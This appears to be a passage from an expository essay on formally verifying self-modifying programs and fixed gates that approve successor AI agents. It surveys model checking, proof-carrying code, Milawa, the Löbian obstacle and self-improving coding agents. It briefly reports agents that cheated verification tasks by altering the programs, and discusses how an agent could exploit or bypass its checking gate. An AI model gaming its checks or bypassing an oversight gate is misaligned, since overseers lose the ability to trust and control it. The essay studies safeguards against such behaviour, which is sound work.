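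In the first tank controller, the first phase consists of lines 1 and 2, with the number 10 in line 1. Line 2 changes that number to 40, and the second phase begins at line 3. Line 2 writes 40 again in every later round, so the later phases all have the same code.

The program at the start of each phase becomes a node in a "program evolution graph". An edge leads from one program to another if a phase of the second can directly follow a phase of the first. The phase semantics of a program is the set of all finite paths through this graph. It leaves out the individual steps within a phase, but Dalla Preda and colleagues prove that it contains exactly the sequences of programs that real runs produce.

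The example program has 14 instructions and reads numbers in a loop. In each round it copies two of its instructions to unused memory and replaces the originals with a do-nothing instruction and a jump to the copies. A run that reads only two numbers goes through six versions of the program. Each round uses three more memory locations, so the number of versions has no limit.

Dalla Preda and colleagues describe all versions of a self-modifying program with a single finite automaton. They represent each version as a finite automaton whose transitions are simplified instructions, then merge these automata. The result accepts every sequence of instructions that some version might contain, and possibly others that never occur. A virus scanner can use it to decide whether a suspicious file might be a variant of a known program.

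A gate could use such an automaton to prove that no future version will contain a certain kind of instruction. The automaton describes the form of the code but not the values of the data, so the gate could not use it to prove that a tank never overflows. The method suits programs that rewrite themselves with a fixed set of simple transformations, as most classic metamorphic malware does. If a program reads numbers from outside and runs them as instructions, the automaton has to allow any instruction.

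### Rules that replace other rules

Touili and Ye use a model in which the possible changes are known in advance. It is based on a pushdown system, which is a finite automaton with a stack for keeping track of unfinished procedure calls. Rules determine how the system moves and what it does to the stack. In the self-modifying version there are also rules of the form

p —(r₁, r₂)→ p′

A modifying rule moves the system from point p to point p′, removes rule r₁ from the rules in force, and adds rule r₂. Both r₁ and r₂ can themselves be modifying rules.

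All the rules come from a fixed, finite list. If the list has n rules, at most 2ⁿ sets of rules can be in force, so pairing every point with every set translates the system into an ordinary pushdown system. Existing algorithms can then decide what is reachable. But 40 rules allow about 1.1 trillion sets, so Touili and Ye developed algorithms that work on the self-modifying system directly. These algorithms use a finite automaton to represent a possibly infinite set of situations, and add transitions to it until it covers everything the system can reach.

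In *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019), the same researchers extend the method to linear temporal logic, and so to eventualities. They applied their tool to 892 self-modifying malware programs, and it detected some that well-known antivirus products had missed. This is a much larger test on real code than MCVETO's, but recognising malware is a different task from approving a successor, because a gate that overlooks a possible run may approve an unsafe program, even if a tool with the same flaw might still recognise most malware. The tool relies on another program, Jakstab, to work out which instructions the code contains and which values it can write, so its result for the original program is only as reliable as Jakstab's analysis.

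The model covers only instructions on the list. Touili and Ye also exclude programs that decompress or decrypt their code before running it, because other tools already handle many of these.

### Proofs that need a person

*Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) presents a program logic, a system of rules for proving facts about programs, in which code is a data structure like any other. The method does not need a list of possible instructions. A person states what must be true whenever a given piece of code starts to run, and the proof assistant Coq checks the proof. The paper's examples are short programs, including some that generate code as they run and a boot loader, which copies an operating system's code from disk and jumps to it.

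The logic can handle new code if someone can state a suitable property of it. Touili and Ye criticise the method because a person must supply the invariants by hand. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* automates part of this work with an analyser that finds memory-safety properties. The researchers proved the analyser correct in Coq and ran it on several of the programs that Shao and colleagues had set as challenges.

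### Known repertoires and new code

If a program only chooses among versions that its designers have listed, its text is another variable with finitely many values. For example, a controller with ten fixed rules that it can drop, restore and reorder has 9,864,101 possible versions. A computer could check each one separately if a single check were fast. Touili and Ye's algorithms handle this kind of rewriting automatically, although large sets of versions may still require too much computation.

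A program that writes new code has no such list, so a proof about all its future versions needs a property they all share, like the 30-litre limit. MCVETO may find one by refinement. Phase semantics can find properties of the code's form, and the logic of Shao and colleagues works with any property a person can state and prove. None of these methods has found such a property for a program that designs its own successors, which is the kind of program Fallenstein's argument was about.

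Steinhardt's proposal avoids part of the problem by checking each new program when it appears, which removes the need to predict which programs the system will write. But something must ensure that every new program is checked, including those that later successors propose.

### How AI agents accept changes to themselves

Most current AI agents that write new code rely on tests to check it. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* produced one new coding agent in each of 80 rounds. Its best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, two collections of programming tasks. The system chooses parents for new agents from an archive, and a new agent can enter the archive without scoring higher than its parent. An agent's score affects its chance of being chosen, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance because a weak agent may have useful descendants. As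 a result, changes that make an agent worse can enter the archive.

The agents could not edit the code that maintains the archive and selects parents. Some related systems have fewer fixed parts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how productive its descendants are likely to be. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

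Even agents that work on formal proofs may accept changes to themselves without a proof. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs and programs for formal verifiers to check. The system also changes its own workflow, and each change is kept or rejected based on an evaluation on development tasks.

Stricter tests reject more proposals. *Veritas* (2026) put candidate edits through a mechanical check of their form and then a set of benchmarks. In 32 rounds, it accepted two edits for general use and two more for one benchmark each. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a statistical test that allots a smaller share of a fixed error budget to each successive edit, much like the method of Wu and colleagues. Although the agent can adjust only three settings, the paper leaves open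 whether the test's guarantee holds when the agent's proposals exploit weaknesses in it and each accepted edit changes the conditions for the next.

### Agents made of rules

Finite models are easier to use if the agent is finite. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon 2011, first published in 2000) describes agents whose plans are finite automata. The agents learn by making small changes to their plans. A checker verifies each plan before use and again after every change, and the agent repairs the plan if it violates a constraint. This is very close to what Steinhardt proposed in 2013, except that the plan is already a finite automaton and so needs no abstraction. Gordon mainly wanted to make the repeated checks fast enough for the agent to respond in time.

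A similar-sounding preprint from July 2026, Garrone's *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, represents a controller as a finite set of rules. When a diagnostic test detects a failure, the system applies one of a few predefined edits, such as adding a rule, deleting one or changing its priority. It then runs the edited controller again in simulations that it did not use to find the repair.

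Garrone tried this on a simplified inventory problem in which a business has limited money to order stock. No single edit repaired failures caused by a lack of resources. Some other edits helped, but the system rejected them because the controller still broke a threshold or guardrail. When Garrone removed a rule that smooths out orders, the orders fluctuated too much, and a single edit repaired the controller.

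The experiments show that the procedure can find and repair one deliberately introduced fault and can reject inadequate repairs. "Verification" here means further simulation, which covers only the runs that the simulator produces, unlike a check of a finite abstraction. The set of rules is finite, but the procedure does not use this to prove anything that holds for all runs.

Other systems test edited rules against past experience. In *Memento 3* (2026), an agent revises a rulebook that describes how its surroundings behave, then turns the rulebook into a program. It accepts the revision only if the program exactly reproduces every recorded observation and a language model judges that the program matches the rulebook. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) accepts a new predicate only if it works on stored runs and improves at least one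 measure without worsening any protected measure. Both tests can expose a bad revision, but neither covers situations the agent has not recorded.

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) comes closer to Steinhardt's idea. A language model writes a controller as a list of rules and repairs it with small edits. Before deployment, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that the controller meets its requirements in a finite model of the system. If PRISM does not finish within 15 minutes, the controller counts as not verified, which corresponds to "unsure". The guarantee depends on the probabilities in the model. The method applies to short lists of rules, not to the large programs that coding agents edit.

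Edits can also change the specification. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) uses a shield that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. The shield is built from a specification in a restricted form of temporal logic. If the environment violates one of the specification's assumptions, the system repairs the specification while the agent runs, weakening the specification's goals as little as it can. This is useful when the original assumptions were wrong, but a gate for self-modifications would need a fixed specification.

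### Proofs for agents that call language models

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for changing agents without using finite models. It uses Dafny to prove that a newly written agent satisfies its specification on every valid input. A language model, the planner, writes the agent's program, which may call other language models. Each call has a contract that defines acceptable outputs. A wrapper repeats the call until an output satisfies the contract, and uses a verified substitute if none does. The wrapper is similar to the filter that Melo and colleagues proposed.

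Dafny can then verify the whole program from the contracts without predicting what the models will produce. The proof holds for all possible values of the models' parameters, so the system can later train the models for better performance without invalidating it.

In one test, agents handled customer service for an airline, and the specification required every action to follow the company's policies. Earlier experiments had found that unconstrained agents broke such policies in 68 to 76 per cent of conversations. The verified agents never broke them and completed 52.6 per cent of the tasks with a fairly small model. In another test, agents had to add the hints that Dafny needs to verify existing programs. Some earlier agents had cheated by altering the programs, so the specification prohibited changes to the original code. The new agents succeeded on 97 per cent of the problems, compared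 with 86.9 per cent for the best alternative.

These results are encouraging because the agents became both safer and more capable. But Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs that meet a specification still perform badly, so they use scores to choose among the verified agents. The proofs also rely on checkers that people supply and trust, such as one that decides whether an action follows the airline's policies. And the agents can't rewrite the planner or the verifier, which produce and approve new agents, so the proofs don't cover changes to those parts.

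## Whether a checker can approve its own successors

The planner and verifier behind SEVerA's agents stay fixed. In Steinhardt's sketch, the gate also stays fixed and only chooseAction changes. Fallenstein had in mind a program that may eventually replace all of its parts, including the one that judges replacements. Much of the disagreement between Steinhardt and Fallenstein depends on whether a gate must be able to approve changes to itself.

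### A gate that never changes

A gate that never changes can guarantee a safety property for any number of successors. The argument for this is informal rather than a published theorem, so its premises need careful checking.

Let w be the present state of the world, and call some states bad. After every step the running program may propose a successor, q. A fixed gate C examines q and w, always finishes, and answers "yes" or "unsure". If it answers yes, q takes over; otherwise the old program carries on. C answers yes only if it finds a set R of world states that meets three conditions:

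1. R contains w.
2. R contains no bad state.
3. From any state in R, every step that q can take leads to a state in R.

C must also confirm that q cannot alter C or install new code without C's approval. If a finite abstraction shows that q is safe, the reachable blocks together form such a set.

We can prove by induction that at every time step the world is in the set that C found for the program in charge. This is true at the start if the designers put the first program through C. Suppose it is true at some step. The program acts, and by condition 3 the next state is still in its set. If no successor takes over, the claim is true at the next step. If C accepts a successor in the new state, then by condition 1 that state is in the successor's set, so the claim is still true. The claim therefore holds at every step, and by condition 2 the world never reaches a bad state.

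In the tank example, suppose 70 litres or more is bad. The first policy pours in 10 litres, and the set "below 24 litres" meets the conditions. When the tank holds 20 litres, the program proposes pouring in 30. The set "below 64 litres" works for that policy, since the next level is below 32 + 30 + 2 = 64. Later, when the tank holds 60 litres, the program proposes going back to pouring in 10. "Below 24" no longer works because it doesn't contain the current level, but "below 64" does, so C accepts.

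C would reject a policy of always pouring in 40 litres, because that takes the tank above 70. It would reject the policy even if the program planned to replace it after one step, because nothing guarantees the replacement. The program could instead propose a policy that pours in 40 litres once and then returns to 10 by itself.

### What the induction assumes

The proof relies on one fact about C, that its three conditions are enough to ensure safety. The designers can prove this in a few lines of ordinary mathematics, and so can the program. The proof doesn't need the principle that whatever a theory proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory T from proving that principle about itself, but T can still prove that everything one particular checker accepts is safe.

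Steinhardt's stronger alternative is a gate that accepts q whenever somebody supplies a proof in T that q, if left in charge, never reaches a bad state. The induction then needs a step from "T proves that q is safe" to "q is safe". For safety properties, the consistency of T is enough, provided the steps of the world model can be computed exactly. If q could reach a bad state, a finite run would show it, and T could prove that the run occurs, contradicting the proof that q is safe. Designers who use ZFC can assume that it is consistent, as most mathematicians do, but a program that reasons in ZFC cannot prove this. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) avoids this problem for safety claims by giving each successor a different theory.

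So even a gate that relies on T can protect an unlimited series of successors, provided the gate stays fixed and checks only what each program does while in control. The Löbian obstacle appears when a proof about q must also cover everything q's successors will do, as the Gödel machine's target theorem must.

This answers part of the argument from the millionth successor. The designers can say that the millionth program is safe because it passed C, without understanding its design or assuming that the program before it reasoned well. But the induction does not show that C would ever accept such a program, since it would also hold for a checker that rejected everything. Nor does it address Fallenstein's doubt about whether a very intelligent program could have a simple enough safety proof.

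The assumption that no program can bypass the gate is also a strong one. In the discussion under *AI reflection problem*, a forum post written after a 2011 talk by Yudkowsky, one commenter proposed a similar design. A lower program O acts in the world. A higher program M, which cannot modify itself, searches for proofs that another version of O would have a higher expected utility, and installs that version when it finds a proof. The commenter thought that the restriction on M would lose little speed, because O can become a self-modifying program, and that M would find many easy improvements to O without running into Löb's theorem.

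The commenter admitted that the model treats programs as if they were outside the universe, so O might accidentally destroy the hardware that M runs on while digging for minerals. Another participant asked whether M would then have to reason about being modified by O. For the fixed gate, the bad states therefore have to include "C is damaged or altered", and the model of the world has to include the computer. Confirming that a robot never damages a particular machine is much harder than confirming that a program never writes to certain memory addresses, which is routine.

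### Tasks left to the next program

The induction does not work for eventualities. Suppose a button must be pressed at some point, and C accepts any program that would press it if it were not replaced. One such program waits nine steps and presses the button on the tenth. If it proposes a fresh copy of itself on the ninth step, C accepts the copy, which does the same thing nine steps later. This can repeat forever, so that no program ever presses the button even though each one passes the check.

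Steinhardt's condition has the same weakness when a program applies it repeatedly. A successor might earn nothing for ten steps while it reorganises its data, then earn more per step than the present program ever would. It satisfies the condition because its utility eventually overtakes the present program's and stays ahead. But if another such successor replaces it on the ninth step, and every later successor is replaced in the same way, the system never earns anything, even though each change was an improvement on its own.

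Fallenstein and Soares describe a purer case, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that someone will press it later still. The button gets pressed either way, so it concludes that waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent waits forever.

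This agent's mistake comes from trusting its successor's reasoning. In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version, pressing the button has a utility of 1, and waiting has whatever utility the next version of the agent obtains. The agent presses unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. If its theory contains the principle that whatever the theory proves is true, it can prove this, and so it waits. If it uses ZFC, the proof fails and it presses. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and warn that any method of removing the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

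Using a different theory at each step does not help if each one fully trusts the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. This means that every structure that fits them contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. Such a theory can prove that the button will be pressed at some time t even if it stays unpressed at every ordinary time, because t can be one of the extra numbers.

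### Counting the handovers

A counter can stop a series of programs from postponing a button press forever. Each program carries a whole number, and until one of them presses the button, the gate accepts a successor only if its number is lower than the current program's. The gate still requires each program to press the button if it isn't replaced. The number cannot fall forever, so if no earlier program presses the button, some program will be the last to take over and will press it.

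If the first program has the number 5 and no program takes more than 10 steps, there are at most six programs, and one of them presses the button within 60 steps in total. The rule about the counter is a safety property, because any violation happens at a particular handover, so the induction covers it. The counter is a ranking function over the series of programs as well as over the steps of each one.

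The drawback is that a program whose counter has reached zero must refuse every further change, however good, until it finishes the task. Starting the counter at a million makes this unlikely but allows the task to take about 10 million steps. An agent that starts with the theory T₇ has a similar limitation, since it can justify only seven rewrites. The counter is less restrictive because the gate can reset it each time the program completes a task, so it limits the number of changes between completions but not the total.

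A gate could also make each successor inherit its predecessor's deadline. If the first program has 60 steps to press the button and a successor takes over after 20, the successor has 40 left. This allows any number of handovers, but no successor may go past the original deadline, even when the extra time would be useful. For Steinhardt's condition, the successor could inherit the date by which its predecessor was due to be ahead.

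Discounting removes the paradox from the button example because it makes a later press worth less, so pressing now is better than waiting. *Vingean Reflection*, a report on the open problems after a MIRI workshop, says the existing solutions handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but are "by no means satisfactory". Because they handle both problems, it is hard to see what is still wrong with them.

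### A safety module and a sorting routine

A program that never changes its checker can't fix the checker's limitations. If it kept the tank's first checker, for example, it would keep missing improvements that a checker tracking the difference between the two tanks can approve.

In this case the program can have the better checker without replacing the gate. The proof that a finite abstraction is sound works for any division into blocks, including blocks that depend on two tanks at once. The designers can therefore hold fixed only the part that tests a given division, and let the program choose the blocks by any method. A bad choice leads to "unsure", never to a wrong approval. The program still can't adopt a kind of argument that the fixed part doesn't recognise.

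A participant in the 2013 discussion used a thought experiment to ask what happens when an AI can change its own safety check. The AI controls a robotic arm in a box that contains a puppy, cake ingredients, and a red button that kills the puppy. A safety module blocks any plan that has a non-negligible probability of the button being pressed, and any plan whose effects it cannot predict. The thought experiment assumes that the module's code has no bugs. The cakes turn out badly, so the designers let the planner rewrite the AI's program, including the safety module, as long as the module approves each change. The participant asked whether the puppy is now in danger, and whether the AI can still improve.

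One reader answered that the AI would be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because nobody designed the module with self-modification in mind. Nobody replied when the participant then asked whether the module would really refuse to let the planner make a small change, such as replacing bubble sort, a slow way to sort a list, with merge sort, which is much faster on long lists.

A module that can analyse code should be able to approve this change without judging the AI's reasoning. Both routines sort items into the same order and keep equal items in their original sequence, so they return identical lists. The rest of the program receives the same data as before and makes the same decisions. Merge sort needs more memory and takes a different amount of time, so the module also has to check that the AI has enough memory and that the arm's movements do not depend on how long sorting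 takes.

Replacing the safety module is different because its output decides which plans go ahead. To predict the effect of a new module, the old one would have to check every plan the new one might approve. It can avoid this by requiring a proof that the new module blocks everything the old one would block. The new module might use less memory or run faster, and the puppy would be as safe as before, but the new module could not approve reasonable risks for a better cake that the old one would block.

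### Proving only what the old system proves

Participants in the discussion of *AI reflection problem* considered a similar condition for theorem provers, which one of them credited to Wei Dai, who had proposed it on a mailing list years earlier. A system A₁ may switch to a system A₂ if it can prove that the two prove the same statements:

A₁ proves: for every statement P, A₁ proves P if and only if A₂ proves P

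If A₂ is a copy of A₁, this is trivially true. A program that uses this rule can therefore adopt a prover just like its own, which the agent in Fallenstein's toy example could not do.

One participant objected that the rule does not justify itself. Knowing that A₂ proves the same statements as A₁ does not show that those statements are true. To show that, A₁ would have to prove at least its own consistency, which it cannot do. A₁ could adopt a policy of taking any action that is good assuming A₁ is consistent, and this would let it copy its prover. But it could not justify copying the policy, because it has no proof that actions that are good under that assumption are good without it.

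The objection is correct for an agent that must justify every part of itself, including its decision rule. It doesn't apply if the designers build the rule into a part of the program that stays fixed. The program then installs a new checker whenever it has the required proof, and only the designers need a reason to think the rule is good.

Suppose T proves that the old gate accepts every program that the new gate accepts. If both gates always finish, the designers only need T to be consistent to trust this result. If it were false, the new gate would accept some program that the old gate rejects. T could prove the outcome of running both gates on that program, so T would be inconsistent. A program could replace its gate in this way any number of times, and the induction for the fixed gate would still hold, because every accepted program would also have passed the original gate.

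### Milawa

Jared Davis built a theorem prover called Milawa that replaces its own proof checker under such a rule. *A self-verifying theorem prover*, his 2009 doctoral thesis, starts with a checker, Level 1, that accepts only proofs made of the most primitive steps and is short enough for people to check by reading it. Each of the ten checkers that follow accepts kinds of steps that the ones below it do not. Level 2 adds rules for propositional logic, Level 10 can rewrite expressions when certain conditions hold, and Level 11 resembles a simplified version of ACL2, a prover that companies use to verify hardware.

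To install a new checker, Milawa needs a proof of this statement:

If the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ has a proof that Level 1 accepts.

The current checker verifies that proof, and then the kernel, the small core of the program, makes the switch. Each new checker has to match Level 1, not just its predecessor, so errors cannot build up from level to level.

The statement has the form "if B proves φ, then A proves φ", which leaves open whether φ is true. Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if A proves φ, then φ", so Milawa can prove the statement about each new level without running into the obstacle.

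*Milawa*, Davis's short description of the project, says that the higher levels accept "only the same formulas" as the first checker, but their proofs are shorter and quicker to check. Moore, in a talk also called *Milawa*, points out that when Level 11 accepts a formula, nobody has to generate the Level 1 proof, because Davis proved that one exists if there is enough time and memory to write it down. In practice time and memory are limited, so a gate that is only allowed to become faster could still gain a great deal, because a faster checker can confirm theorems that would have been out of reach.

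To install the levels, Davis used the finished prover to find the proofs and then translated them into forms that the lower levels could check. The roughly 13,000 theorems took up 8 gigabytes, and checking them took 16 hours. Milawa shows that a program can safely replace its checker with a much more powerful one, but Davis, rather than the program, designed all eleven levels.

Someone still has to trust the logic that Milawa starts from, and consistency is not enough to justify that trust. The statement above is that a Level 1 proof exists, and a consistent theory can prove this even when there is no such proof. For example, Peano arithmetic remains consistent if we add the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, but the resulting theory proves that every formula has a proof. A kernel based on this theory would let someone install a checker that accepts everything.

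Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, dealt with this by using a different prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its 1,700-line kernel follows that logic. They also proved that Jitawa, the system that runs the kernel, executes it correctly. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and an unverified 200-line C program. Together these results show that Milawa can never prove a false statement, no matter how anyone switches its checkers. The theorem assumes that the processor behaves as they modeled it.

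HOL4 could prove this because its logic is stronger than Milawa's. By Gödel's theorem, Milawa could not have proved it about itself. This arrangement fits the needs of Steinhardt's side, since people use a stronger theory once, from outside, to justify the fixed part, and the program never has to justify that part itself. Fallenstein wanted a program that can repeat the designers' argument when it builds something entirely new, and this arrangement doesn't provide one.

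### Reflection in higher-order logic

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a specialist in verified software, tried to build a small agent that could do this. In 2015 they published a tool for HOL4 that lets a user infer φ from a proof that φ is provable. The tool does not contradict Löb's theorem because it assumes that a very large infinite set exists, which the logic of HOL4 cannot prove. HOL4 with this assumption justifies accepting what ordinary HOL4 proves, much as the theory T₁ justifies accepting what T₀ proves.

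*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes the next step, an agent intended for Botworld. Botworld is a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. Like Fallenstein and Soares's agent, this one combined an untrusted suggester with a simple verifier that checks the suggester's proofs. The goal was for the agent to replace itself with a provably safe agent of the same design. "Safe" might mean, for example, that a certain robot survives.

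An approach called model polymorphism is meant to keep the agent from running out of theories. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton 2019), an interview with Kumar, explains that the agent proves an action safe for an arbitrary, unspecified number of further steps. An agent with a definite number, such as 100, would have to give its successor 99.

By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. They could also draw on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and on Candle, a self-verifying prover that was still unfinished. Two practical problems slowed them down. First, the agent has to run the suggester and then check its output, but verified methods for letting one program run another's code were still a research topic, so they copied the suggester's code into the agent's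 program. Second, the proofs had to contain a complete copy of Botworld and its definitions, and the time their 2015 tool needed grew faster than the number of definitions.

Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that finishing the agent would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the tools it builds on. They thought it looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected. Two years later, Kumar told Creighton that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. They had built much of the infrastructure and learned what a proof would require, but had not proved the theorem.

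This is weak evidence against Fallenstein's approach, since the obstacle was difficult engineering rather than a flaw in the idea. It does show that her approach requires much more than Milawa's, whose levels need proofs only about proof checkers. The Botworld agent has to include a description of its world, its goals and its own logic in every proof.

### Who writes the proofs

If every proposed change has to come with a proof, the gate can be simple, but somebody has to write the proofs. George Necula turned this division of labour into a method called proof-carrying code in 1997. Suppose an operating system has to run a small program from an unknown source. The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory the program may read and write. It also has a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The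 program's author sends the code with a proof of its formula. The operating system recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof.

The operating system's check doesn't depend on who wrote the code or how they found the proof. If an attacker alters the code, its formula changes and the old proof normally fails. If the proof still works, the altered program is safe too. Necula and Peter Lee had tried the idea on packet filters, which are short programs that select network messages. Checking a proof took a few milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than the usual ones because nothing had to supervise them while they ran.

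This is a working version of Steinhardt's alternative, with a fixed checker and an untrusted proposer. The checker was not always small. Andrew Appel noted in 2001 that in one commercial version, the procedure that produces the formula was 23,000 lines of C, any of which might contain a bug. The trusted part of a theorem prover can be smaller. Davis and Myreen mention HOL Light, whose core has about 400 lines, and point out that when a simple program checks the results, the program that finds them can be as large and unreliable as one likes.

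Today a language model could be that program, although its success would depend heavily on the verifier, as the earlier results for Dafny, Verus and Lean show. Zhe Ye and colleagues (2025) tested models separately on writing code and proving it correct, using 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote correct code for well over half of the tasks, but at the first attempt it proved the code correct for fewer than 5 per cent.

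Proofs about large existing systems are a better guide to what a new checker would require. Kyle Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested the tool Rango on theorems from real Coq verification projects, and it proved 32 per cent of them. Such theorems are usually single steps in a longer proof that a person has already planned. SEVerA's agents did much better in Dafny, but they only had to add hints to existing programs, and Dafny's solver did much of the reasoning.

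When a proof fails, a self-modifying program loses only the time it spent and the proposed improvement, so even a low success rate may be good enough for small changes to a policy. Replacing the checker is a bigger task. Davis needed thousands of connected theorems to justify his ten new levels, and none of these tests required a model to plan and complete a proof of that size.
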